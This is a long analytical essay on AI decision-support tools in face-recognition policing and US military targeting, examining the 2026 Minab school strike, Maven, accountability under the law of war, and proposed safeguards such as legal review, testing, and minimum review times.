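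In November 2026, a Kentucky judge allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to proceed with a wrongful-arrest suit over a face recognition match. Vizcay Osorio had been jailed over a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Judge Chad Meredith ruled that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He refused to grant the detective immunity at this stage. The detective denies wrongdoing.

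The two rulings are compatible, because the victim had identified Woodruff, whereas the match was allegedly the only evidence against Osorio. Together, however, they suggest that a detective who adds a tainted lineup to a match is safer in court than one who relies on the match alone, even though the lineup may add very little evidence. Detroit's rule addresses this problem, and Yu and Wessler report that Indiana has made a similar rule state law.

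Courts can also exclude evidence from a criminal trial. After a murder in Cleveland in 2024, police found footage of a man walking to a nearby shop and thought he looked like the killer. A regional intelligence centre searched for his face with Clearview AI's software, which returned eight photographs, including two of Qeyeon Tolbert. According to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025), police told a judge that the centre had identified Tolbert, but did not mention the software or the photographs of other people. They then searched his home and found a handgun.

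Even a correct match would have identified only the man who walked to the shop. The officers themselves judged, from unclear footage, that he was the killer. The trial judge excluded the evidence, and an appeals court sent the case back for more detailed findings. In January 2026 the trial judge excluded the evidence again, finding that police had made deliberately false or reckless statements to obtain the warrant. The state has appealed. Excluding the gun gives police a strong reason to be candid, but it may also let Tolbert go free if he is guilty of the murder.

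Written warnings have had less effect. According to Osorio's complaint, his local police department already treated face matches only as leads. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) likewise states that a match alone does not establish probable cause. Such a rule works only if someone outside the investigation can find out when a detective breaks it.

### How uncertainty gets lost in intelligence

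The Cleveland search returned eight photographs, but the judge was given a single identification. Intelligence offices can likewise leave out uncertainty when they pass reports on to one another.

Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail after a face search linked her to bank fraud in Maryland. Someone there had impersonated bank customers and withdrawn thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to an email list of police and private investigators. A member of the list ran the search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that face recognition had identified her. Police in two other counties heard only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case. The first investigation could look to them like confirmation, although all three relied on the same search.

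Intelligence analysts use the term "circular reporting" when a claim from one source seems to be independently confirmed because several reports repeat it. AI could make this harder to notice. For example, a program might mistranslate an intercepted call, three agencies might repeat the translation, and another program might summarise their reports for a minister as "three sources".

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets official standards for American intelligence analysts, addresses part of the problem. It requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and distinguish evidence from assumptions. It also defines terms of probability numerically, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55 per cent.

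Words such as "likely" are easy to misuse when a conclusion depends on several AI outputs. Suppose software identifies a speaker, translates the call and locates the phone, and each output independently has an 80 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all three are right is only 51 per cent. A summary that calls each step "likely" would be accurate, but a minister could easily take the whole story to be likely too.

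Governments were losing caveats from intelligence reports long before they had language models. The 2004 Butler review found that the British government's public dossier on Iraq's weapons left out warnings in its internal assessments about how limited the intelligence was. Citations would help a reader trace a claim to its source, but they don't show which reports software ranked too low for anyone to read. An analyst could disclose this gap by stating, for example, that software ranked 2,000 messages and that she read the first 50.

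### Redress after an arrest and after an air strike

Unlike a person killed in an air strike, someone wrongly arrested can usually say where he was and may have a lawyer to help prove it. Military reviewers may not even contact a strike's survivors, as apparently happened with Barakat.

An arrest can also lead to a trial, in which the defence can challenge the evidence and see material that might help the accused. Tolbert's lawyers could contest the warrant because it had a written application and a judge could hear their objections. An air strike normally involves neither a written application nor a judge. A legal adviser may review the target beforehand, but the adviser works for the armed force planning the strike and does not represent the people who might die.

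Civil suits can make more information public. The ACLU's page on *Williams v. City of Detroit* includes depositions, expert reports and an internal police memo. Without that lawsuit, the public would probably not know that a supervisor had approved the match in four minutes. Lawsuits have made fewer military records public, although NPR obtained the Barisha files that way.

Redress in policing is still slow and uncertain. Williams waited almost four and a half years for his settlement, and Woodruff lost her case in 2025, having received nothing. Both had the advantage of suing officials of the country they lived in, whereas foreign victims of an air strike face the immunities and secrecy rules described earlier.

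On paper, the law of war demands more checking. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, while Levy found no such general duty for a detective who knows of no evidence of innocence. A 15-minute drive to a suspect's house would surely be feasible. But Woodruff could at least put her argument to a judge and get a public answer.

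## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the United States and Israel's war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Most of the dead were children. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, and the US military still listed it as a military site.

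The case closely resembles variant C of the clinic example, in which the army had the decisive report but kept it in a database that nobody searched. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so most of what the public knows about decisions inside the US military comes from current and former officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

### A school on a list of military sites

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base inside a single compound. By 2016 there was a fence between them and the school had a separate entrance, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Kumar cites images that date the wall to between February and September 2016, while WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* dates it to about 2017. A commercial image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football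 pitch and playground markings, according to a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026 summarised in Erfan's (2026) newsletter *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. An image from December 2025 showed dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing. The school also had a website with photographs of girls in uniform.

In June 2026, Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg that a US intelligence analyst studying possible future targets in Iran had noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official database that the US military uses to develop targets, and the note never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the site several times in later years and left the entry as it was. Manson's sources for this were all anonymous, and only one dated the note, to 2019. The New York Times had reported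 earlier that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person, which is compatible with Manson's account.

The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and staff enter much of its information by hand. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that MIDB's automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule and that the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. At least two databases that analysts use for notes on images have never been connected to MIDB.

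Officials knew that entries went out of date. According to Manson, some target data on Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 to 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts to update it by hand. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, intelligence agencies spent more than a year updating several thousand old North Korean targets. They could presumably have done the same for Iran, but not in the few days between the order to prepare a large attack and the attack itself.

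Old images are probably not the whole explanation. The New York Times reported that targeting staff used images that were seven years old. By 2019, the wall had gone up and the playground markings had appeared in the commercial image. Someone looking closely could therefore have recognised the school, unless the military's images were older or much less sharp than the newspaper reported.

### The checks before the attack

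Former military leaders told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the base was probably a "deliberate target", which planners select well in advance. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has built a list of such targets over decades, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they see something odd, they can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel for changes. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this at Minab. But reviewers who saw only the old information would have had little reason to.

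Target vetting is a further, optional check of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its Iranian targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the command ordered vetting. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

The most serious allegation comes from CNN, whose sources say the databases carried warnings that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of them say in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" because they were rushing to provide targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that analysts could not update all the information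 in time. If this is right, the commanders did not know about the school but knew that many entries on their list were old.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff of the Pentagon units responsible for reducing harm to civilians by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, according to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation. Central Command's team had reportedly shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. Captain Tim Hawkins, the command's spokesman, denied that only one person had the job but gave no other number. A former Pentagon employee told TribLive that the military's "no-strike list" of protected places was known to be out of date before the cuts, and that work on updating it stopped after them. The cuts therefore did not create the error, but they may have removed people who would have caught it.

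Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected the Maven Smart System to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, and it did not. Missing such a problem because the software raised no alert would be an error of omission. The lack of an alert is reassuring only if the software checks for that kind of problem, and Palantir says that finding faults in the intelligence was not its responsibility.

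In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts and said that AI was unlikely to make such a mistake, while the officials in the September investigation listed overreliance on AI among the causes. Both accounts can be true. People classified the building as military and failed to correct the entry, probably without any help from AI. Years later, other people may have checked the entry less carefully because they thought software was checking it. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Maven could have done this by repeating the old classification if it drew on the official database. The claim in the headline of Erfan's newsletter that the Pentagon blamed AI is therefore too simple.

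### Time per target

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of an extensive assault ordered in late February. Central Command has not published how many people checked the targets, so the staffing figures in the table are invented. They assume that staff had one day to check 1,000 targets, each reviewer worked 12 hours, and one reviewer checked each target.

| Reviewers | Hours of work available | Time per target |
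|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 12 | 43 seconds |
| 10 | 120 | 7 minutes |
| 50 | 600 | 36 minutes |
| 200 | 2,400 | 2 hours 24 minutes |

The times would double if the staff had two days, and halve if two people had to check each target separately. The top row matches the reported size of Central Command's civilian-harm team after the cuts, and the second row matches its size before them. One person could not have usefully checked every target. Ten people could have looked at each target quickly, or skipped isolated radar stations and spent longer on targets near homes and schools.

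A quick check might have been enough at Minab. If checking a target against a recent satellite image and a map takes five minutes, 1,000 targets take about 83 hours, or one 12-hour shift for seven people. Analysts could use a stored copy of the map to avoid the security risk of typing a list of targets into a public search engine. The pace may well have ruled out a thorough study of every site, but it is a poor excuse for failing to compare each one with a recent image, especially since staff could have started checking deliberate targets long before the order to attack.

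### The strike and the number of dead

American and Israeli strikes across Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time, according to US officials. In an interview cited in Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), the provincial governor said that the school was hit at 10.45. It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* puts the number of pupils present at between 170 and 264, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

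The missiles apparently went where the attackers had aimed them. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports, citing several people familiar with the strike, that the school building itself was on a target list. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the weapons were accurate and guided, and that no fault had sent them off course. Accounts differ on the number of missiles. Bloomberg's investigation gives two, Just Security gives three for the compound, and Airwars (2026) gives at least two for the school and a pharmacy next to it.

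Counts of the dead also differ. AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) reports that its journalists could not reach the site to check Iran's figures and that foreign media need the Iranian authorities' permission to report there. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran gave one of the later counts, and Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) discusses the mission's report.

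| Origin of the count | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Iranian state media, in The Washington Post | At least 175 | "Many" |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Unnamed sources, in Manson | Almost 200 | 120 |
| Bloomberg's September investigation, in Erfan | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Just Security | At least 165 | Not given separately |
| UN mission, in Opinio Juris | At least 156 | Not given separately |
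| Airwars | At least 157 | "Vast majority" |

EconoTimes gives the mission's count as 157 deaths. The mission and Airwars reached almost the same minimum death toll months after the strike, and neither works for a government involved in the war. Their figures are therefore the safest to use, though the true number may be higher. Airwars also counts at least 95 wounded.

### What the parties say

President Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame. By July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible", but he also suggested, without evidence, that pictures of American missile fragments might be AI-generated. He said of the inquiry, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." But a US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Cohen's sources say that the military finished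 the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week, and that these indicated the United States was responsible.

The Pentagon says it is still investigating. A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a report in April, which Central Command kept for further review. In May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported in July that members of Congress were demanding the findings. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

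By early July, the military had also not carried out the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant intelligence. A US official told Cohen that the independent inquiry was meant to replace this stage, because agencies involved in the strike should not investigate themselves. Cohen's other sources said that both could have gone ahead at the same time, and that the Pentagon was trying to limit the damage to its reputation. A year earlier, the DIA had contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and its director later lost his job. The official's argument for independence is reasonable but does not explain why an independent report remained unpublished for more than seven months.

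Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The claim about the data is plausible, since the entry came from a government database. The claim about deficiencies is harder to judge without the contract, the training material and whatever Palantir's staff told users about Maven's checks. Palantir shares the blame if a demonstration led users to think that Maven looked for old data, but if its staff told them that it did not, the users should have looked themselves.

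Anthropic's Claude model was part of Maven at the time, but reports disagree about what it did. The Decoder says that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents, and Defense One warns against treating it as the system that ran Central Command's operations. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the command used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". None of these reports shows that Claude processed the Minab file. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* If that is true, the company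 cannot tell whether its model contributed to such a mistake.

The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab, in line with Cooper's general assurance. He is probably right, but we cannot infer from this what the person who approved the target could see or how long they had to look at it.

### What changed afterwards

Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it, and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". Some personnel had reportedly expected Maven to do something very close to this already. The change suggests that the check was technically possible, so it is fair to ask why nobody had ordered it before the war. It does not prove that Palantir was negligent. American courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of negligence,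 because that would discourage companies from making repairs.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April. According to Manson, who saw the unpublished document, it calls for everyone involved in targeting to share standardised intelligence and not rely on local databases. This addresses the failure at Minab, but changing the doctrine does not by itself connect the databases. The Pentagon has also announced an initiative on AI agents. Some targeting experts hope that software could compare every target with public services such as Google Maps and send any contradictions to a person. This would probably have caught the error at Minab. It would not help with a new school that is missing from the map, and staff who came to rely on the software might stop looking for such cases.

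Cohen's sources say that Central Command "locked down" what the inquiry had learned from interviewing service members. They say that only a handful of officers can read it, although commanders still striking Iran could have used it to avoid another mistake. About two dozen Democratic senators have asked what the Pentagon is doing to prevent a recurrence.

### The legal dispute

In September 2026 the UN Human Rights Council's mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission noted that the United States had not answered its requests for information. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) summarises the mission's reasoning as being that the United States recklessly failed to verify the target. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal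 court would apply. The finding also concerns a state, so it leaves open which people, if any, a court could convict.

Both legal commentaries that followed criticized the mission's reasoning, but neither defended the strike. The Opinio Juris article calls the mission's war-crimes analysis unconvincing but says the United States has committed war crimes in this conflict. Rona thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

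One difficulty is that "indiscriminate" usually describes an attack that is not aimed at a specific military objective, such as shelling a whole district because enemy troops are somewhere in it. At Minab, the attackers aimed precise weapons at a particular building that they took to be military. Rona had written in an earlier article, *The Iranian School Strike*, that the charge was possible but normally applies to attackers who are indifferent to what they hit. The mission's view is easiest to defend if commanders knew that many entries on their list were wrong and fired at all of them anyway, since that is a kind of indifference. But if every reckless failure to check makes an attack indiscriminate, there is little difference between failing to take precautions and committing a war crime. Additional Protocol I also requires more than recklessness for its own crime of indiscriminate attack,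 because the attacker must know that the attack will cause excessive civilian harm.

In his earlier article, Rona argues that the strike almost certainly breached the duty to take precautions, because looking at the site would have revealed the playground and murals. He doubts that it breached the rule of distinction if the attackers honestly thought the building was military. Proportionality does not arise, because the attackers did not know there was any civilian harm to weigh. Failing to take precautions is not a crime under the Rome Statute. Rona, who helped draft the document that defines the Statute's crimes, says that states deliberately left it out because they thought the standard too vague.

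He finds a crime in American law instead. The US War Crimes Act covers violations of certain articles of the 1907 Hague Convention, one of which requires attackers to take "all necessary steps" to spare buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity. Rona thinks that a school in an Islamic republic can count as such a building. He adds that the Act allows the death penalty for war crimes that cause death, so there is no time limit on prosecution and a future administration could bring charges. The weak point is that the article does not mention schools, and courts are supposed to read unclear criminal laws in favour of the accused. It would also be odd for criminal liability at Minab to depend on whether the pupils had religion lessons.

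Kumar focuses on recklessness. She argues that any reasonable commander would require regular updates of satellite images, so that staff have current ones when a war starts. In her view, investigators should therefore ask whether the school was on a no-strike list and, if so, why nobody consulted it. If there was no list for Minab, she argues, attacking on a school day may itself have been reckless. More than 100 US-based international law experts took a similar position in April. They said the strike probably broke the law of war and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

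Kumar acknowledges the obstacles to prosecution. Whether recklessness is enough is disputed, and the US military generally reads "willfully" as requiring intent. Its criminal code doesn't list war crimes as such, so prosecutors would have to use ordinary offences such as involuntary manslaughter. Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer, says applying these offences to targeting is like forcing a square peg through a round hole. Under the US Law of War Manual, poor military judgement is not by itself a breach of the duty to take precautions.

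Her argument has become stronger since April, because CNN later reported that commanders had bypassed warnings about old data. The warnings would be evidence that the commanders were aware of the risk, but a prosecutor would need the warnings themselves and proof of who had read them, rather than the word of anonymous officials. *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026), published on 17 November as the first part of a two-part analysis, uses the available evidence to examine whether the strike violated the law of war. That question comes before criminal guilt, and the evidence for a breach of the duty to take precautions is already strong.

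A trial is unlikely soon. Rona sees no prospect of an American prosecution under the present administration, and neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory without joining, but that would expose its own officials to prosecution too. Some other countries' courts can try foreigners for war crimes, so anyone implicated might risk prosecution by travelling abroad. Rona thinks those who made the policies are easier to prosecute than those who carried out the attack. An officer who fired the missile would be liable only if he knew the order was unlawful or if it was plainly unlawful, and an order to strike an IRGC base would not have looked unlawful.

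### Who knew, and who could have acted

The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported in March that many officers in several agencies would have been responsible for checking the data. The table shows what the main participants reportedly knew and what they could have done about it. Much of the table relies on the anonymous accounts.

| Who | What they reportedly knew | What they could have done |
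|---|---|---|
| The analyst in 2019 | The building had become a school | Made sure that the people running the target database knew |
| The DIA, which runs that database | It had long-standing faults | Connected the other tools to it, or had staff copy corrections across |
| Staff who reviewed the site later | Perhaps only the old listing | Compared it with a recent image |
| Senior commanders | Much of the target intelligence was old | Ordered vetting, or postponed the doubtful targets |
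| Hegseth | Retired military leaders had objected to the planned cuts | Kept the civilian-harm staff |
| Palantir | Which checks Maven made | Told users what it did not check, or added the check earlier |
| Anthropic | Probably nothing about this target | Little about this target once the model was in Maven |
| The crew who fired | Probably coordinates and a description | Very little |

An analyst had known about the mistake for years, so the case is not what philosophers call a responsibility gap. The outcome also did not depend on a machine behaving unpredictably. If Maven passed on an old entry without a warning, it probably worked as designed. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

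The military had made similar mistakes without such software. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because databases still listed the embassy at its old address. Crootof (2026) compares Minab with the 2015 hospital strike in Kunduz and a 2021 strike in Afghanistan that killed 10 civilians, and calls Minab "yet another preventable tragedy". The United States called each of the earlier two strikes a tragic incident or mistake. "Mistake" is accurate, but it draws attention to the last few minutes before the strike, when the crew could do almost nothing.

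Most of the people in the table seem to have been negligent, to different degrees. The analyst did more than anyone else by recording the change and perhaps telling a colleague, and might reasonably have expected the tool to pass the information on. The later reviewers seem more negligent because checking the site was their job, though they would have an excuse if nobody gave them recent pictures. Those who ran the database had known for years that corrections could get lost. AI seems to have mattered mainly because it let a small staff quickly prepare a very long list, and because some of them thought it was also checking the list. Rona warns that spreading responsibility this way is itself dangerous, because people have less reason to prevent mistakes they are unlikely to be held accountable for.

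The senior commanders may have been reckless, not just negligent. If they read the warnings and approved the targets anyway to save time, they knowingly took the risk. They have a better defence if the warning was a routine label on thousands of entries and everyone had learned to click past it. In that case, some of the blame belongs to whoever let it become routine. Interviews that Central Command has not released may show which happened.

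## Safeguards proposed before and during use

Staff could have caught the error at Minab years before the strike or in the last hours before it. The safeguards that lawyers, engineers and legislators have proposed also apply at different times, from when an army considers buying software to when an officer approves a target. The clinic case, in which an officer strikes a supposed ammunition store that has become a clinic, is useful for comparing them.

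### Legal review

When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the state to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Defence ministries carry out these reviews themselves, mostly in secret, and only a minority of states have said they have a regular procedure.

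It is disputed whether decision-support software counts as a weapon or method of warfare. A ministry could argue that a program that only ranks reports is not a weapon. But a method of warfare is a way of fighting, and an army that takes hundreds of targets a day from a ranked list has arguably adopted a new one. A state can also review such software voluntarily.

A useful review would look at how officers will use the software as well as how it works. In variant C, where the software did not search the medical service's database, the lawyers would ask whether an officer following the normal procedure could verify a target as Article 57 requires. They could then approve the software only on the condition that the medical records are added.

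A review becomes a formality if it happens only once, because an update can change how the software ranks reports. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the US Senate in June, would require a new review after material changes to a system's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets. However, the bill exempts semi-autonomous weapons that cannot act autonomously, and its definition of "semi-autonomous" includes weapon systems that point out and prioritise targets for a person. The bill therefore seems not to require a review of targeting software, because the exemption applies if the software is part of a weapon system and the requirement does not cover it otherwise.

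### Testing on the right kind of target

Testers run the software on sites whose use they already know and count its mistakes. The sites must resemble those it will analyze in the war, because its accuracy can vary by location. Maven's success rate, for example, was lower in the Philippines than in Afghanistan.

The test must also be large enough. Suppose an army wants software that mistakes fewer than 5 per cent of clinics for military buildings, and the software gets 20 out of 20 clinics right. Software that is wrong 5 per cent of the time would pass that test 36 per cent of the time. To bring that chance below 5 per cent, the test would have to require 59 correct clinics in a row. If the army wanted an error rate below 1 per cent, the test would have to require 299. An army may struggle to find that many confirmed clinics in one country, and should then admit that it does not know the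 error rate.

Testing must continue after an army starts using the software. The ICRC warns that machine-learning systems can fail in ways nobody could anticipate in testing, and that an enemy's deceptions can quickly make the training data obsolete. Testing also needs to cover the officers who use the software. The HALO Act says tests "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject a recommendation, but it does not require this.

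The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed one official from each of ten Pentagon AI projects. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the officials said their teams had identified risks in using their system in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

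Testing can become a formality if the supplier chooses the test cases or the testers lack staff. The Pentagon's budget request for the coming year would cut funding for its operational testing office by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A Senate committee wants the office to check more AI systems. Outsiders cannot easily judge the quality of testing because, as Opinio Juris notes, armed forces deploy these tools without transparent testing.

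### A named official who accepts the risk

Before an army uses the software, one official could sign a statement of its known error rates, the databases it does not search and the conditions for its use. In variant C, the signature would show who had accepted software that did not search the medical records. The official would also find it harder to claim ignorance, having had to enter an error rate or write that nobody had measured it.

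The HALO Act would require a "designated commander" to be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed. It defines this person as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. In a large campaign, one admiral could be accountable for thousands of strikes, most of them never seen by that admiral. The rule also leaves out the people who built, tested and bought the software. Jovana Davidovic, a professor who studies military ethics, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions drive the outcome. A better rule would require two signatures, one for the software and one for the strike.

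The case for a named official is based more on incentives than on measured results. Naming an official who cannot refuse or delay the software only makes a more senior person the scapegoat. Officials also need expert advice, and the Pentagon may not have enough experts to give it. The GAO found that the division that teaches the department about responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

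### Patriot, Aegis and the effect of training

Some of the best evidence that doctrine and training change how much people rely on automation comes from *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), which compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to shoot them down. With either system, the crew can identify a threat by hand, let the system identify it but do the firing themselves, or let the system fire unless someone stops it.

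The Army's 2002 guidance for Patriot made automatic engagement, the fastest setting, the default because crews have very little time to react to a ballistic missile. Critics of the training said it emphasised rote drills over judgement. Patriot's good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also made crews readier to trust it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had classified as enemy missiles. The first shootdown killed both crew members of a British Tornado, and the second killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

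In some of these incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to confirm the engagement and did. A researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues concluded that a semi-automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. But poor training was only one cause. A Pentagon advisory board found in 2005 that a series of human and machine failures had led to the deaths, and it criticised Patriot's displays, software and operating procedures.

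The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment used to request an aircraft's identification might be faulty, but told them to assume the aircraft was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. Such a warning does not make sailors cautious about firing if the rule is to fire when in doubt.

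In 1988, the crew of the *Vincennes* reported that the Iranian airliner was descending when Aegis correctly showed it climbing, the opposite of the Patriot crews' mistake.

The two services had very similar machines but taught their crews to use them differently, which suggests that crews learn over-reliance partly from their organisation. But the accidents happened in different wars 15 years apart, and there were too few of them to show which approach is safer.

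Training should sometimes teach operators to trust the machine. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who must keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers because correcting the computer makes a crash more likely. An army needs test results before it can decide whether to teach operators to trust targeting software.

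Kahn and colleagues recommend that users qualify on a system and, where appropriate, qualify again after it changes. For targeting software, the exam could include clinics that the software has mislabelled as ammunition stores, and the examiner could count how many of these errors the trainees catch. A slide presentation would also count as training, but attending it would not show whether trainees could find an error.

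### What the officer sees, and when

An officer could record his own judgement before the software shows its answer. The designers would have to hide the answer until he had done so, and his commander would have to allow the time. The army could then measure how often the software changed officers' judgements and whether it improved them, and investigators would have evidence of what an officer thought before he saw the answer.

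Answering before seeing the advice may do little to stop bad advice from swaying people. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiments answered first, and they still changed their answers in most cases where the robot disagreed. The method works even less well for target nomination, because an officer who sees only nominated buildings already knows that the software has classified them as military. An army could mix 20 randomly chosen buildings with 80 nominated ones and ask for a judgement on all 100. If an officer calls every building military, his judgement is probably worth little. However, reviewing the extra buildings would take a quarter more of his time.

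Software could also display contrary information and indicate what is missing. In variant C, the officer would have known what to ask for if the display had included the line "Not searched: army medical service". In variant B, where the report on the clinic was 40th on the list, the software could move any report that contradicted the building's classification to the top, whatever its relevance score. The HALO Act would require prompt feedback on the quality and sufficiency of a system's data. Palantir's additions to Maven after Minab have a similar purpose, but nobody has published results showing how well they work.

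People learn to ignore warnings that appear too often. If 900 of 1,000 target files carry a warning about old images, the warning does not help anyone choose which files to check first. Kahn and colleagues describe a civilian example. The driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. When Tesla recalled two million cars in 2023, it made the alerts more prominent and had the software suspend Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Suspension is probably the stronger measure because it adds a consequence for ignoring alerts, but the effect of the changes was still unclear in 2024. Targeting software could similarly hold back a file with old images until someone attached newer images or explained why that was impossible.

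### Minimum times and the military case for speed

A rule could set a minimum review time for each target or limit how many targets one person may approve in a shift. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends that Congress require a minimum decision time, but only for autonomous lethal engagements. If the requirement also covered targets that software recommends, a ten-minute minimum would limit one reviewer to 72 targets in a 12-hour shift, and checking 1,000 targets would take 14 such shifts.

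A timer records how long a file was open, but the officer may have decided after ten seconds and waited out the remaining time. Staff can get around a limit on approvals by combining several buildings into one "target". Grouping buildings this way could have been dangerous at Minab, where the school had once been part of the base. The evidence that slower decisions protect civilians is mostly indirect. The ICRC, for example, cites the US Army's 2016 advice on "tactical patience".

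Officers have good reasons to resist a fixed delay. A rocket launcher may fire or drive away within ten minutes, and people may die while a reviewer waits out the delay. An enemy who decides faster may also win the battle. In a January 2026 speech, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued more broadly that military AI is a race in which the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Kahn argues that requiring human control can overload people already under stress and so cause accidents.

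However, Hegseth was complaining about staffing and committee cycles that take months or years. He may be right that the Pentagon adopts software too slowly, but that does not make ten minutes too long for a building that has been on a target list for decades. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a coalition replies that Congress can reserve the decision to kill for humans and still leave the military free to use AI. Speed can also get an army's own people killed, as the Patriot deaths show.

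The military case against a minimum review time is strongest for incoming missiles and for targets that will soon move. A workable rule could exempt missile defence and troops under fire, and let commanders shorten the minimum for other urgent targets if they record the reason. The exceptions might become routine, but inspectors could at least count them. If officers have only seconds to decide, most of the checking has to happen beforehand, when the army tests the software and maps hospitals and schools.

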